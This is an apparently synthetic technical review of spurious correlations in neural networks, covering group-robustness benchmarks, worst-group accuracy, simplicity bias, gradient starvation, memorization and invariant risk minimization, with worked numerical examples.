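# Correcting spurious correlations in neural networks: prototype and attention methods compared with invariance-based training

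## Spurious correlations and how reliance on them is measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a property of the input and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the standard example, a neural network learns to classify photographs of birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in its training set have water behind them. When shown a mallard in front of a bamboo forest, the network outputs "landbird" because it relies on the background rather than the bird.

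The bird's bill, feet and plumage are core features because their relation to the label holds wherever people will use the classifier. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as one nature reserve or one hospital, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. A group is a set of examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The mallard in the forest belongs to the group "waterbirds on land".

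Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), ignores groups and environments. It pools all the training examples and picks the network f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from its label yᵢ. The network can use any feature that lowers this average, and the background lowers it considerably. Relying on the background is harmless while new photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution, such as photographs from a forest lake where the ducks rest on the bank. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal predictor as the one with the smallest expected loss in the worst of all possible environments. This predictor is hard to find because nobody has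 data from every environment.

Which features count as core depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds in the world as well as in the dataset. This correlation is spurious when the task is to classify birds, but if the task were to classify habitats, the bird would be the spurious feature. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish such world-induced correlations from sampling-induced ones, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

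Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few papers in a first sample of 65 that relied on a formal causal definition. They describe four standards that researchers apply instead: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalizes, whether a human would use it, and whether it does harm. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense but not in the practical one. For example, tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, but the link is stable enough to predict one from the other fairly well. The division into core and spurious features follows the generalization standard, so a non-causal feature can still be a core one.

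Researchers also disagree about how strong a spurious correlation can be. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label, but Steinmann and colleagues object that even a correlation of exactly one can be spurious. This matters in practice because under a perfect correlation, the groups that would expose the shortcut are empty, so their accuracy cannot be computed.

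### Three ways in which the correlation arises

**The label generates the spurious feature.** A causal diagram shows this as label → spurious feature → input, where each arrow means that one variable influences the next. Grunenwald and colleagues create this structure in text by inserting a token before words such as "the" and "of". The token agrees with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test data. Waterbirds, the dataset behind the mallard example, has the same structure. To build it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a background chosen according to its label. They used water for 95% of waterbirds and land for 95% of landbirds.

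**A common cause produces both the spurious feature and the label** (spurious feature ← common cause → label). *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that predicts from the text of a product review whether users will vote it helpful. Suppose that books tend to get warmer reviews than other products, and that people who buy books are also more likely to vote reviews helpful. Product type then influences both the sentiment and the votes, so a classifier can learn to treat praise as a sign of helpfulness. It will do worse on a site that sells few books. In the artificial version by Grunenwald and colleagues, a hidden coin toss influences the label in the same way everywhere, while the spurious feature copies the coin with an error rate of 1% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 100% at test time.

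**Selection of the data links the label and the spurious feature.** Both affect whether an example is included in the dataset (label → inclusion ← spurious feature). Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set for predicting star ratings that contains only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror and high ratings are correlated in the sample, though they need not be across all films. Selection changes only how often each combination of genre and rating appears. For this case, Grunenwald and colleagues therefore leave the text unchanged and drop examples until feature and label agree in 70% of those that remain in one training environment and 90% in the other. They test only on examples in which the two disagree.

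### What "confounder" strictly means

Only the common-cause case contains a confounder in the strict sense. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that confounding arises in epidemiology when an exposure and an outcome share an uncontrolled common cause, and that the remedy is to condition on that cause by comparing cases in which it has the same value. A label-generated feature has no such common cause, since it is an effect of the label. With selection, the linking variable is an effect of the other two. Epidemiologists call this variable a collider, and conditioning on it creates bias instead of removing it.

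A variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome is not necessarily a confounder. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that statisticians once used roughly that definition, but work on causal inference found variables that meet it and introduce bias when an analyst controls for them. They instead define a confounder as a variable, fixed before the exposure, that belongs to some minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that removes the confounding when an analyst controls for all of it but not for any smaller part of it.

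According to Steinmann and colleagues, many machine-learning papers use "confounder" more loosely, to mean the spurious feature itself. In the bird example, the two usages can refer to different features. If a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to, then those characteristics, which are the core feature, are the confounder in the strict sense. In a method paper, however, "removing the confounder" means removing the influence of the background.

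The mechanism also decides what a corrected model should look like. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing the unwanted feature, with all else fixed, leaves its output the same. Nobody observes both versions of a naturally occurring document, but invariance implies a statistical pattern in ordinary data, and the pattern differs from case to case:

- If the text causes the label and a common cause (with no selection) links the label to the unwanted feature, predictions must have the same distribution at every value of that feature.
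- If the label causes the text, predictions need to match only among examples with the same label. The same holds where the text causes the label and selection alone produced a purely spurious link.

Enforcing the wrong condition can remove useful signal. In the Waterbirds training set, 98% of the images with a land background show landbirds, compared with 15% of those with a water background. A perfect classifier therefore predicts "landbird" much more often on land backgrounds than on water backgrounds, and penalizing that difference would push it toward errors.

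### The recurring datasets

Five datasets recur in this literature. For the first four, the table gives the group sizes in the training data, taken from LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. The NICO figures come from He, Shen and Cui (2019), *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, and cover the whole collection before any split.

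| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | landbird or waterbird | land or water background | landbirds: 3,498 on land, 184 on water; waterbirds: 56 on land, 1,057 on water |
| CelebA (faces) | blond or not | gender | not blond: 71,629 women, 66,874 men; blond: 22,880 women, 1,387 men |
| CivilComments (online comments) | toxic or not | mention of a demographic identity | not toxic: 148,186 without, 90,337 with; toxic: 12,731 without, 17,784 with |
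| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | contradiction, entailment or neither | negation word in the second sentence | contradiction: 57,498 without, 11,158 with; entailment: 67,376 without, 1,521 with; neither: 66,630 without, 1,992 with |
| NICO (images) | 19 kinds of animal and vehicle | context, such as "on grass" or "running" | 188 contexts; depending on the class, 83 to 215 images per context on average |

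The correlations differ greatly in strength. On Waterbirds, the background alone predicts the label correctly about 95% of the time. In CivilComments, 58% of toxic comments mention an identity, compared with 38% of non-toxic comments. The table shows the version of CivilComments with four groups, none of which is small. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for naturally occurring shifts, uses the same comments but measures performance over 16 groups that separate the identities. Results from the two versions are not comparable.

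Unlike the other datasets, NICO was designed to let researchers vary the shift themselves. He and colleagues describe settings that include a random split, a change in the proportions of the contexts, and tests on contexts that never occur in training. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) uses a subset in which each animal appears in seven contexts of unequal frequency during training and in additional contexts at test time. For example, dogs are most often on grass in training and appear on snow only in the test. The usual measure in this setting is out-of-distribution accuracy on the new contexts. Low accuracy may not be due to the shift alone, because the images are hard to classify even without one. Under a random split, a network that He and colleagues trained from scratch reached only 49.6% accuracy on the animals.

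### Worst-group accuracy

For the other four datasets the standard measure is worst-group accuracy. One computes accuracy separately in each group and reports the lowest value. An invented example shows why the average will not do. Take 1,000 bird photographs in the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, and a classifier that leans on the background:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
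| Landbirds on land | 730 | 715 | 97.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 38 | 24 | 63.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12 | 5 | 41.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 220 | 206 | 93.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The average accuracy is 95% and the worst-group accuracy is 41.7%. If the classifier got all twelve waterbirds on land wrong, the average would still be 94.5%.

Real networks behave much like this. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ERM on CelebA, and it reached 94.8% average accuracy on test data but only 41.1% on the worst group. The two figures were 97.3% and 60.0% on Waterbirds, and 82.5% and 65.7% for a language model on MultiNLI. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the same models classified at least 99.9% of even their worst training group correctly. A higher average also does not imply higher worst-group accuracy. When they trained the CelebA network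 with a much stronger penalty on large weights, its average accuracy rose to 95.8% and its worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8%.

Worst-group accuracy can be imprecise because the worst group is often small in the test set too. CelebA has only 180 test photographs of blond men, so if they are the worst group, a single photograph changes the result by more than half a percentage point. Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set has balanced backgrounds within each class so that it includes enough examples of the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does the same. The classifier in the example scores 95% with this weighting, but would score about 78% on a plain count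 over the Waterbirds test set.

If future data consist of the same groups in new proportions, worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on overall accuracy (sampling error aside), because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies. This bound is no longer guaranteed if the data within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports a test that changed the mix of species inside the minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the existing methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

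A low score on a group does not prove that the model relies on the spurious feature, since the group may simply be difficult. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) measures reliance more directly, as the relative drop in accuracy from data in which the correlation holds to data in which an intervention has broken it. The most direct check is the stress test that Veitch and colleagues formalize, which changes only the unwanted feature and tests whether the prediction changes. This is easy with cut-out birds, whose backgrounds can be swapped, but much harder with text, because there is no general automatic way to reverse the sentiment of a review and leave the rest as it was.

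Researchers who agree on these measurements still disagree about where to intervene. Some train for invariance. They use data from several environments to seek a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in all of them, which is the aim of invariant risk minimization (IRM). This can work only if the spurious correlation varies between the environments. Others estimate the bias inside the learned representation and remove it, using either prototypes, which are vectors that stand for a class, a part of an object or a confounder, or attention, which weights each location or token according to the input. They have to assume that the bias can be removed without also removing the signal. A third group holds that ordinary training already learns the core features and, as LaBonte and colleagues put the hypothesis, gives too much weight to the spurious ones in the last layer. If so, keeping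 the features and refitting the final classifier, usually on balanced data, is enough, and much of the other two groups' methods is unnecessary.

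## Why ordinary training picks up the confounding feature

If the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, a network that also uses the spurious (loosely, "confounding") feature makes fewer errors on the training distribution, so minimizing the average loss favors using both. This does not explain why networks rely on the background in Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label and the background doesn't match it in 5% of the training images. A network could fit every training example there without using the background.

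### Simplicity bias

Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions. Researchers have often credited this tendency, called simplicity bias, with making networks generalize well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its costs in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature's axis, the boundary needs four pieces.

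Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one linear coordinate and 49 five-band coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. They trained several kinds of network on it, then shuffled coordinates between test examples. Shuffling all 49 banded coordinates left accuracy unchanged, while shuffling the linear one reduced it to chance. The same networks could learn the banded coordinates, reaching 100% accuracy once the linear one was removed. The result was similar for images that each showed a handwritten digit (0 or 1) above a photograph (a car or a truck). Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

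Spurious features usually predict the training labels less well than core features do, so another of their experiments is closer to the bird problem. They added noise to the linear coordinate until it could predict only 95% of labels. The other coordinates, now with seven bands each, remained perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the linear coordinate alone and reached about 95% test accuracy.

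It is less certain that this explains failures on natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence for such extreme bias comes from semi-synthetic datasets, because "feature" has no general definition. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features tend to be the simple ones, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) offers some support for this. Networks relied almost exclusively on the spurious feature (which the study calls the confounder) when it was as simple as the brightness of the background or the opacity of a watermark.

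### Gradient starvation

One mechanism behind simplicity bias follows from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. Once one feature is enough to classify an example confidently, the example barely changes the weights, and the network stops learning other features from it. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

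A small linear model shows the effect. The training set has 100 examples with labels y = +1 or −1. The core feature equals y in every example. The spurious feature equals 5y in 95 examples and −5y in the other five, so it is larger than the core feature but less reliable. The classifier computes f(x) = w₁ × core + w₂ × spurious, predicts the sign of f, and starts with both weights at zero.

At the start of training, all examples count equally in the gradient, so the first step moves the weights in the direction of the average of y times each feature. This average is 1 for the core feature and (95 × 5 − 5 × 5)/100 = 4.5 for the spurious one. With weights in the ratio 1 to 4.5, the margin y·f(x) is proportional to 1 + 22.5 for the majority and 1 − 22.5 for the five exceptions, so the classifier gets every exception wrong.

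After one step of size 0.5 on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), the core weight is 0.25 and the confounding weight is 1.125. The pull of a majority example falls from 0.5 to about 0.003, and the average pull on the core weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The five exceptions account for 95% of that remaining pull. Without them, the average pull would fall to 0.0015, and the core weight would barely grow further.

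In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a binary task with two coupled features of unequal strength, for a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. They propose a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident from one feature, so it continues to learn from the rest.

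In Colored MNIST, the label depends on a digit's shape, with 25% of labels flipped, and color agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A network trained with ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached 23.7% test accuracy, and one trained with the spectral decoupling penalty reached 68.4%. Both networks had learned color, since each scored 9.4% on blank images that contained only color. The ERM network was completely confident in these predictions, but the spectral decoupling network was not, so digit shape could outweigh color in its predictions when both were present. On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%.

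The Colored MNIST result is weaker evidence for starvation than it may appear. Color predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, so a network would be expected to rely on it somewhat even without starvation, and the settings were tuned on the test environment. Pezeshki and colleagues also note that starving the weaker features can protect against overfitting when the dominant feature remains reliable at test time.

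### Statistical skew

In the linear example, training continues after the first step. The loss now comes almost entirely from the five exceptions, so the next steps lower the spurious weight and raise the core weight. When a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest squared norm (the sum of its squared weights) among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Here the conditions are:

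- w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1 for the majority
- w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1 for the exceptions

Adding them gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, with a squared norm of 1. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives the spurious feature no weight, and a single exception would be enough to produce this result.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from a task of this form because its core feature is fully predictive and as simple as the spurious one, which rules out the usual explanations for ERM's failure. The paper identifies two kinds of skew in the data that still make ERM fail.

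Statistical skew, the imbalance between the numbers of majority and minority examples, matters because gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly. Under the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss, the spurious weight in the example settles near 0.29, where the gradients from the majority and minority examples cancel. The core weight continues to grow, but only with the logarithm of training time t. The ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the core feature's therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most of order ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t, where p is the share of majority examples, so a stronger correlation takes longer to unlearn.

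To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of an image dataset and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. They then duplicated the first copy until it was ten times as large as the second. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin classifier, yet networks trained on the unbalanced data were more vulnerable to shifts in the spurious feature.

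### Geometric skew and memorization

On more realistic data, even the maximum-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to how the norm needed to fit the data without that feature grows with the number of examples. A classifier that uses the spurious feature to fit the majority needs extra norm only for the few minority examples. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the norm needed for the minority and the norm needed for all the data a geometric skew.

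The linear example acquires this skew when the classifier can memorize individual examples. In this version, each example has a private noise coordinate, which equals 10 for that example and 0 for all others. It represents irrelevant detail that identifies one photograph, such as a particular pattern of leaves. The classifier can now fit the data without the core feature. A spurious weight of 0.2 gives each majority example a margin of 5 × 0.2 = 1 and adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared norm. The same weight gives each of the five exceptions a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 from its private coordinate. A private weight of size 0.2 provides that and adds another 0.04. The total squared norm is 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.24, compared with 1 for the core feature alone.

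These are two extreme solutions, and mixtures can have smaller norms:

| Solution | Core weight | Spurious weight | Squared norm | New minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| Core feature plus some memorization of all 100 examples | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | correct |
| Spurious feature plus memorization of the five exceptions | 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 | wrong |
| Maximum-margin classifier | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | wrong |

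The true maximum-margin classifier puts a little weight on every kind of feature. Its core weight is slightly larger than its spurious weight, but the spurious feature is five times as large, so the spurious feature contributes 0.71 to the output and the core feature contributes only 0.18. A new minority example has a private coordinate that was absent from training, so nothing corrects the error caused by the spurious feature. Training accuracy is 100% throughout.

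Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated almost the same setup in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, with a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time. Without example-specific noise, ERM learned the spurious feature first and later switched to the core feature. With the noise, it memorized the minority examples and never switched. They prove a corresponding theorem for linear models trained on very large datasets with a vanishing weight penalty. They conclude that in this setting the harm comes from the spurious correlation and memorization together.

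Their remedy puts more emphasis on examples that a model gets wrong when it has not trained on them. It raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, using group labels only to select the model. Memorization also appears to be concentrated in a small part of a deep network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that interfering with a small set of neurons substantially lowered accuracy on minority examples but barely changed it on majority examples.

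### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

If memorization is part of the problem, models with more capacity to memorize may rely more on spurious features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this effect under reweighting, which makes every group contribute equally to the training loss. On CelebA, they varied the width of an image network. The narrowest network could not fit all its training data and reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy on test data. Networks wide enough to fit all of it scored below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features computed from a fixed pretrained network. The best small model reached 73.4% on the worst group, while models that fitted all the training data reached at most 57.6%.

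Larger models are not always less robust. Under plain ERM, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. In simulations, increasing model size hurt worst-group accuracy only when the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to a noisy core feature. With balanced groups, larger models did better on the worst group.

The linear example shows why reweighting stops working. A small model that cannot memorize has to use the core feature to reduce its loss on the upweighted minority. A model that can fit every training example approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which depends on the positions of the training points, not their weights. Deleting majority examples does change this classifier. If only five of the 95 remain, the groups balance and the classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, even with the private coordinates. Sagawa and colleagues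 found that deletion also works in practice. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, well above the best small model trained on the full dataset.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM), where the label depends only on the core features. With enough data and no penalty on the weights, the fitted model does not rely on the spurious features on average. A ridge penalty, which is proportional to the squared norm of the weights, makes the model rely on the spurious features because it favors spreading weight over correlated features. The penalty that gives the best accuracy on the training distribution lies in a range where this reliance still increases as the penalty grows, so tuning for ordinary test performance selects a model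 that uses the spurious features.

Bombari and Mondelli also show that a random-features model is equivalent to linear regression with a ridge penalty whose effective strength depends on how over-parameterized the model is. Similarly, in the linear example, ridge regression on the core and spurious features alone, with a penalty strength of 1, gives them weights of 0.18 and 0.14, exactly the weights they get from the maximum-margin classifier when the private coordinates are included.

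### From the linear example to deep networks

The features in the example are given as separate coordinates, but a deep network has to construct its own. The core feature may be a complicated function of the pixels, and many image networks average over locations before the last layer, which can mix bird and background in one coordinate. The example also cannot show whether a network that predicts from the background has learned features of the bird as well. Experiments with last-layer retraining suggest that it often has.

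Recent theory addresses some of these gaps. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training under a condition of the same form as the one in the example, where 5 × (2 × 0.95 − 1) = 4.5 exceeds 1. The proof still treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) drops this simplification and analyzes a two-layer network that has to build its core feature. The label depends on whether two input coordinates have different signs, so neither coordinate predicts it alone, while a third coordinate is a linear spurious feature.

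They find that the spurious feature grows exponentially fast at first. Majority examples then have large margins and contribute little to the gradient, which suppresses learning of the core feature, much as in gradient starvation. If the minority share shrinks quickly enough as the number of input dimensions grows, the network gets nearly all majority examples right and nearly all minority examples wrong. This is still true after the network has trained for as long as the same kind of network would need to learn the core feature on its own, up to small factors.

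The outcome changes when the minority share m stays constant. In simulations with a large enough minority, the network learned the core feature later than the spurious one, in different neurons, and did not forget the spurious feature. In an idealized calculation for one neuron, the core feature grows at a rate of 2m(1 − m) ln((1 − m)/m), about three times as fast with a 5% minority as with a 1% minority. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not fully proved this case, but their simulations conflict with the strongest version of simplicity bias, in which a network never learns the complex feature.

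An experiment in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network can learn the complex feature even when ordinary training misses it. The method is to train a network, identify the dominant directions in its weights, and train again while blocking updates along those directions. In a test case with extreme simplicity bias, repeating this process led the network to learn more complex features.

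Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, question the assumption that the spurious feature is always the simple one. They model learning as compression, where a network adopts a more complex feature only if using it shortens the description of the labels by more than the length of the feature's own description. More data can then move a network from a simple shortcut to a complex core feature. But if the unreliable cue is the complex one, more data can make the network learn it, and a smaller training set can be safer.

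## Training for invariance across environments

When training data come from several sources, a spurious correlation may be stronger in one source than in another. Ordinary training pools the sources and so discards this information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures of writers. As a result, researchers can't use the dataset to find out which features of a digit are stable from writer to writer.

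IRM keeps the environments separate to search for a classifier that is optimal in all of them. Each training example needs an environment label, but nobody has to name the spurious feature or supply data from the test environment.

### A predictor that fits worse and travels better

Arjovsky and colleagues begin with a regression in which one input is a cause of the target Y and the other is an effect of it:

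- X₁ is random noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The value of σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Least squares then gives these coefficients:

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ is the same in both environments, but it is also by far the worst fit. When σ² is 10, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the regression on both inputs, so ordinary training (ERM) relies almost entirely on X₂. But a new environment may produce X₂ differently. If it sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y, the predictions of the regression on both inputs are off by more than 900,000, while the regression on X₁ remains as accurate as before.

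To generalize from this example, let Φ be a representation of the input, w a classifier on top of it, and Rᵉ the expected loss in environment e. The IRM objective is:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e

This is a bilevel problem because each constraint contains its own optimization problem. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint requires the average label among inputs with the same representation to be the same in every environment. Suppose birds in front of water are waterbirds 90% of the time in one nature reserve and 80% of the time in another. A representation that contains only the background breaks the constraint, since the best prediction for "water" differs between the reserves, but one that contains only the bird can satisfy it.

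### From IRM to IRMv1

Solving an inner optimization problem for every environment at every training step is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive a workable version, IRMv1, in four steps.

1. They replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from being optimal in each environment. The obvious measure, the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier, behaves badly. Take the representation (X₁, c·X₂) in the regression example, with a w that ignores the second coordinate. The invariant solution is c = 0. If c is tiny but not zero, the environment's best classifier compensates with a huge weight on that coordinate, so the penalty is enormous right beside the solution and falls as c grows.
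2. For squared error they therefore measure how badly w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution: ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖². This is smooth, and it is zero exactly when w is optimal.
3. A loophole remains. Halving Φ and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the penalty by four, so training could shrink the penalty without making anything more invariant. They close the loophole by fixing w. This costs nothing in principle, because Φ can absorb any change in w.
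4. They prove that for linear predictors a single fixed number, w = 1, is enough. Φ then outputs the prediction itself. The violation in step 2 is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and this gradient exists for other losses too.

The result is:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( ∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1 )² ] over Φ

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training never changes w, which is used only to compute the gradient. Multiplying the network's outputs by a number slightly above 1 makes every prediction a little more confident. If the gradient is negative, this would lower the loss, so the network is underconfident in that environment. A positive gradient means that it is overconfident. If the gradient is zero in every environment, rescaling the outputs would not lower the loss in any of them.

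For a binary label y of 0 or 1 and cross-entropy loss, the gradient is the average of f(x)·(p(x) − y), where f(x) is the network's output logit and p(x) is the corresponding probability. Checking one average per environment is much weaker than enforcing the original constraint, which applies to every value of the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that always outputs zero passes this check, and they rely on the ordinary loss term to exclude it. Later counterexamples show that other predictors can pass without being invariant.

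### Colored MNIST by hand

In Colored MNIST, the dataset from the gradient starvation experiments, the two classes are the digits 0–4 and the digits 5–9, and each digit is colored red or green. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time, and color predicts it 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

A color-only predictor outputs +a for one color and −a for the other. Color is right 85% of the time in the pooled data, so the best a is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735. In an environment where color is right with frequency q, the gradient is a·(0.85 − q). This is 1.735 × (−0.05) = −0.087 in the 90% environment, where the predictor is underconfident, and +0.087 in the 80% environment, where it is overconfident. The best shape-only predictor outputs ±ln 3 = ±1.099, which is optimal in both environments.

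| Predictor | Loss (90% environment) | Loss (80% environment) | Summed loss | Gradients | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.845 | −0.087, +0.087 | 10% |
| Shape | 0.562 | 0.562 | 1.125 | 0, 0 | 75% |

ERM selects the color predictor over the shape predictor because its summed loss is 0.279 lower. IRMv1 adds a penalty of λ × (0.087² + 0.087²) = 0.015λ to the color predictor's loss and nothing to the shape predictor's. Of the two, the shape predictor therefore has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.279/0.015, or about 19.

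A network can also combine the two features. The best combination on the pooled data has a summed loss of 0.709 and gradients of ∓0.058, so shape alone has a lower penalized loss only when λ exceeds about 62. Even then, shape alone is not quite optimal, because adding a very small weight on color lowers the loss in proportion to that weight but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square.

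Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on this task, ten times with each method. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in test. A network trained only on grayscale images, which could not use the spurious color feature, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM thus came within about six points of the grayscale network in the test environment, although its test accuracy varied more from run to run than that of the others. IRM's outputs were also not perfectly invariant, particularly where it was most confident, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that those regions contained too few examples.

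### What the theory covers

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments. They assume that the label depends linearly on hidden core variables and that the input is a linear mixture of these and other variables, which may correlate with the label in any way. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r (it keeps r independent directions), the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r training environments that differ enough from one another to rule out other solutions.

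With 20 input dimensions and a representation of rank 10, the theorem requires more than 12 environments. Simulations with 20 dimensions used only three, and IRM still recovered the core weights more accurately than ERM in every variant of the experiment. The researchers therefore regard the theorem as pessimistic. They were unable to prove a similar result for nonlinear models, so the case for IRM in deep networks rests on experiments.

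The theorem supports their strongest claim, that IRM can extrapolate. In the regression example, the invariant predictor works for every σ, while minimizing the larger of the two training losses gives a predictor that works when σ lies between its two training values. They also concede that ERM may be enough when there are data from many environments and a single predictor can reach zero error in all of them.

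### Other quantities to hold constant

IRM holds the optimal classifier constant across environments. Other methods hold something else constant, which changes the kinds of shift they can handle.

**Risk extrapolation** equalizes the loss. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a version called V-REx with the objective

Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

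where m is the number of training environments and β sets the strength of the penalty. Making the losses equal can mean raising the loss in the easiest environment. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 71.5% in training and 68.7% at test with the settings from the IRM paper. A note to their results, which include the IRM figures above, says that some of them came from tuning on the test set.

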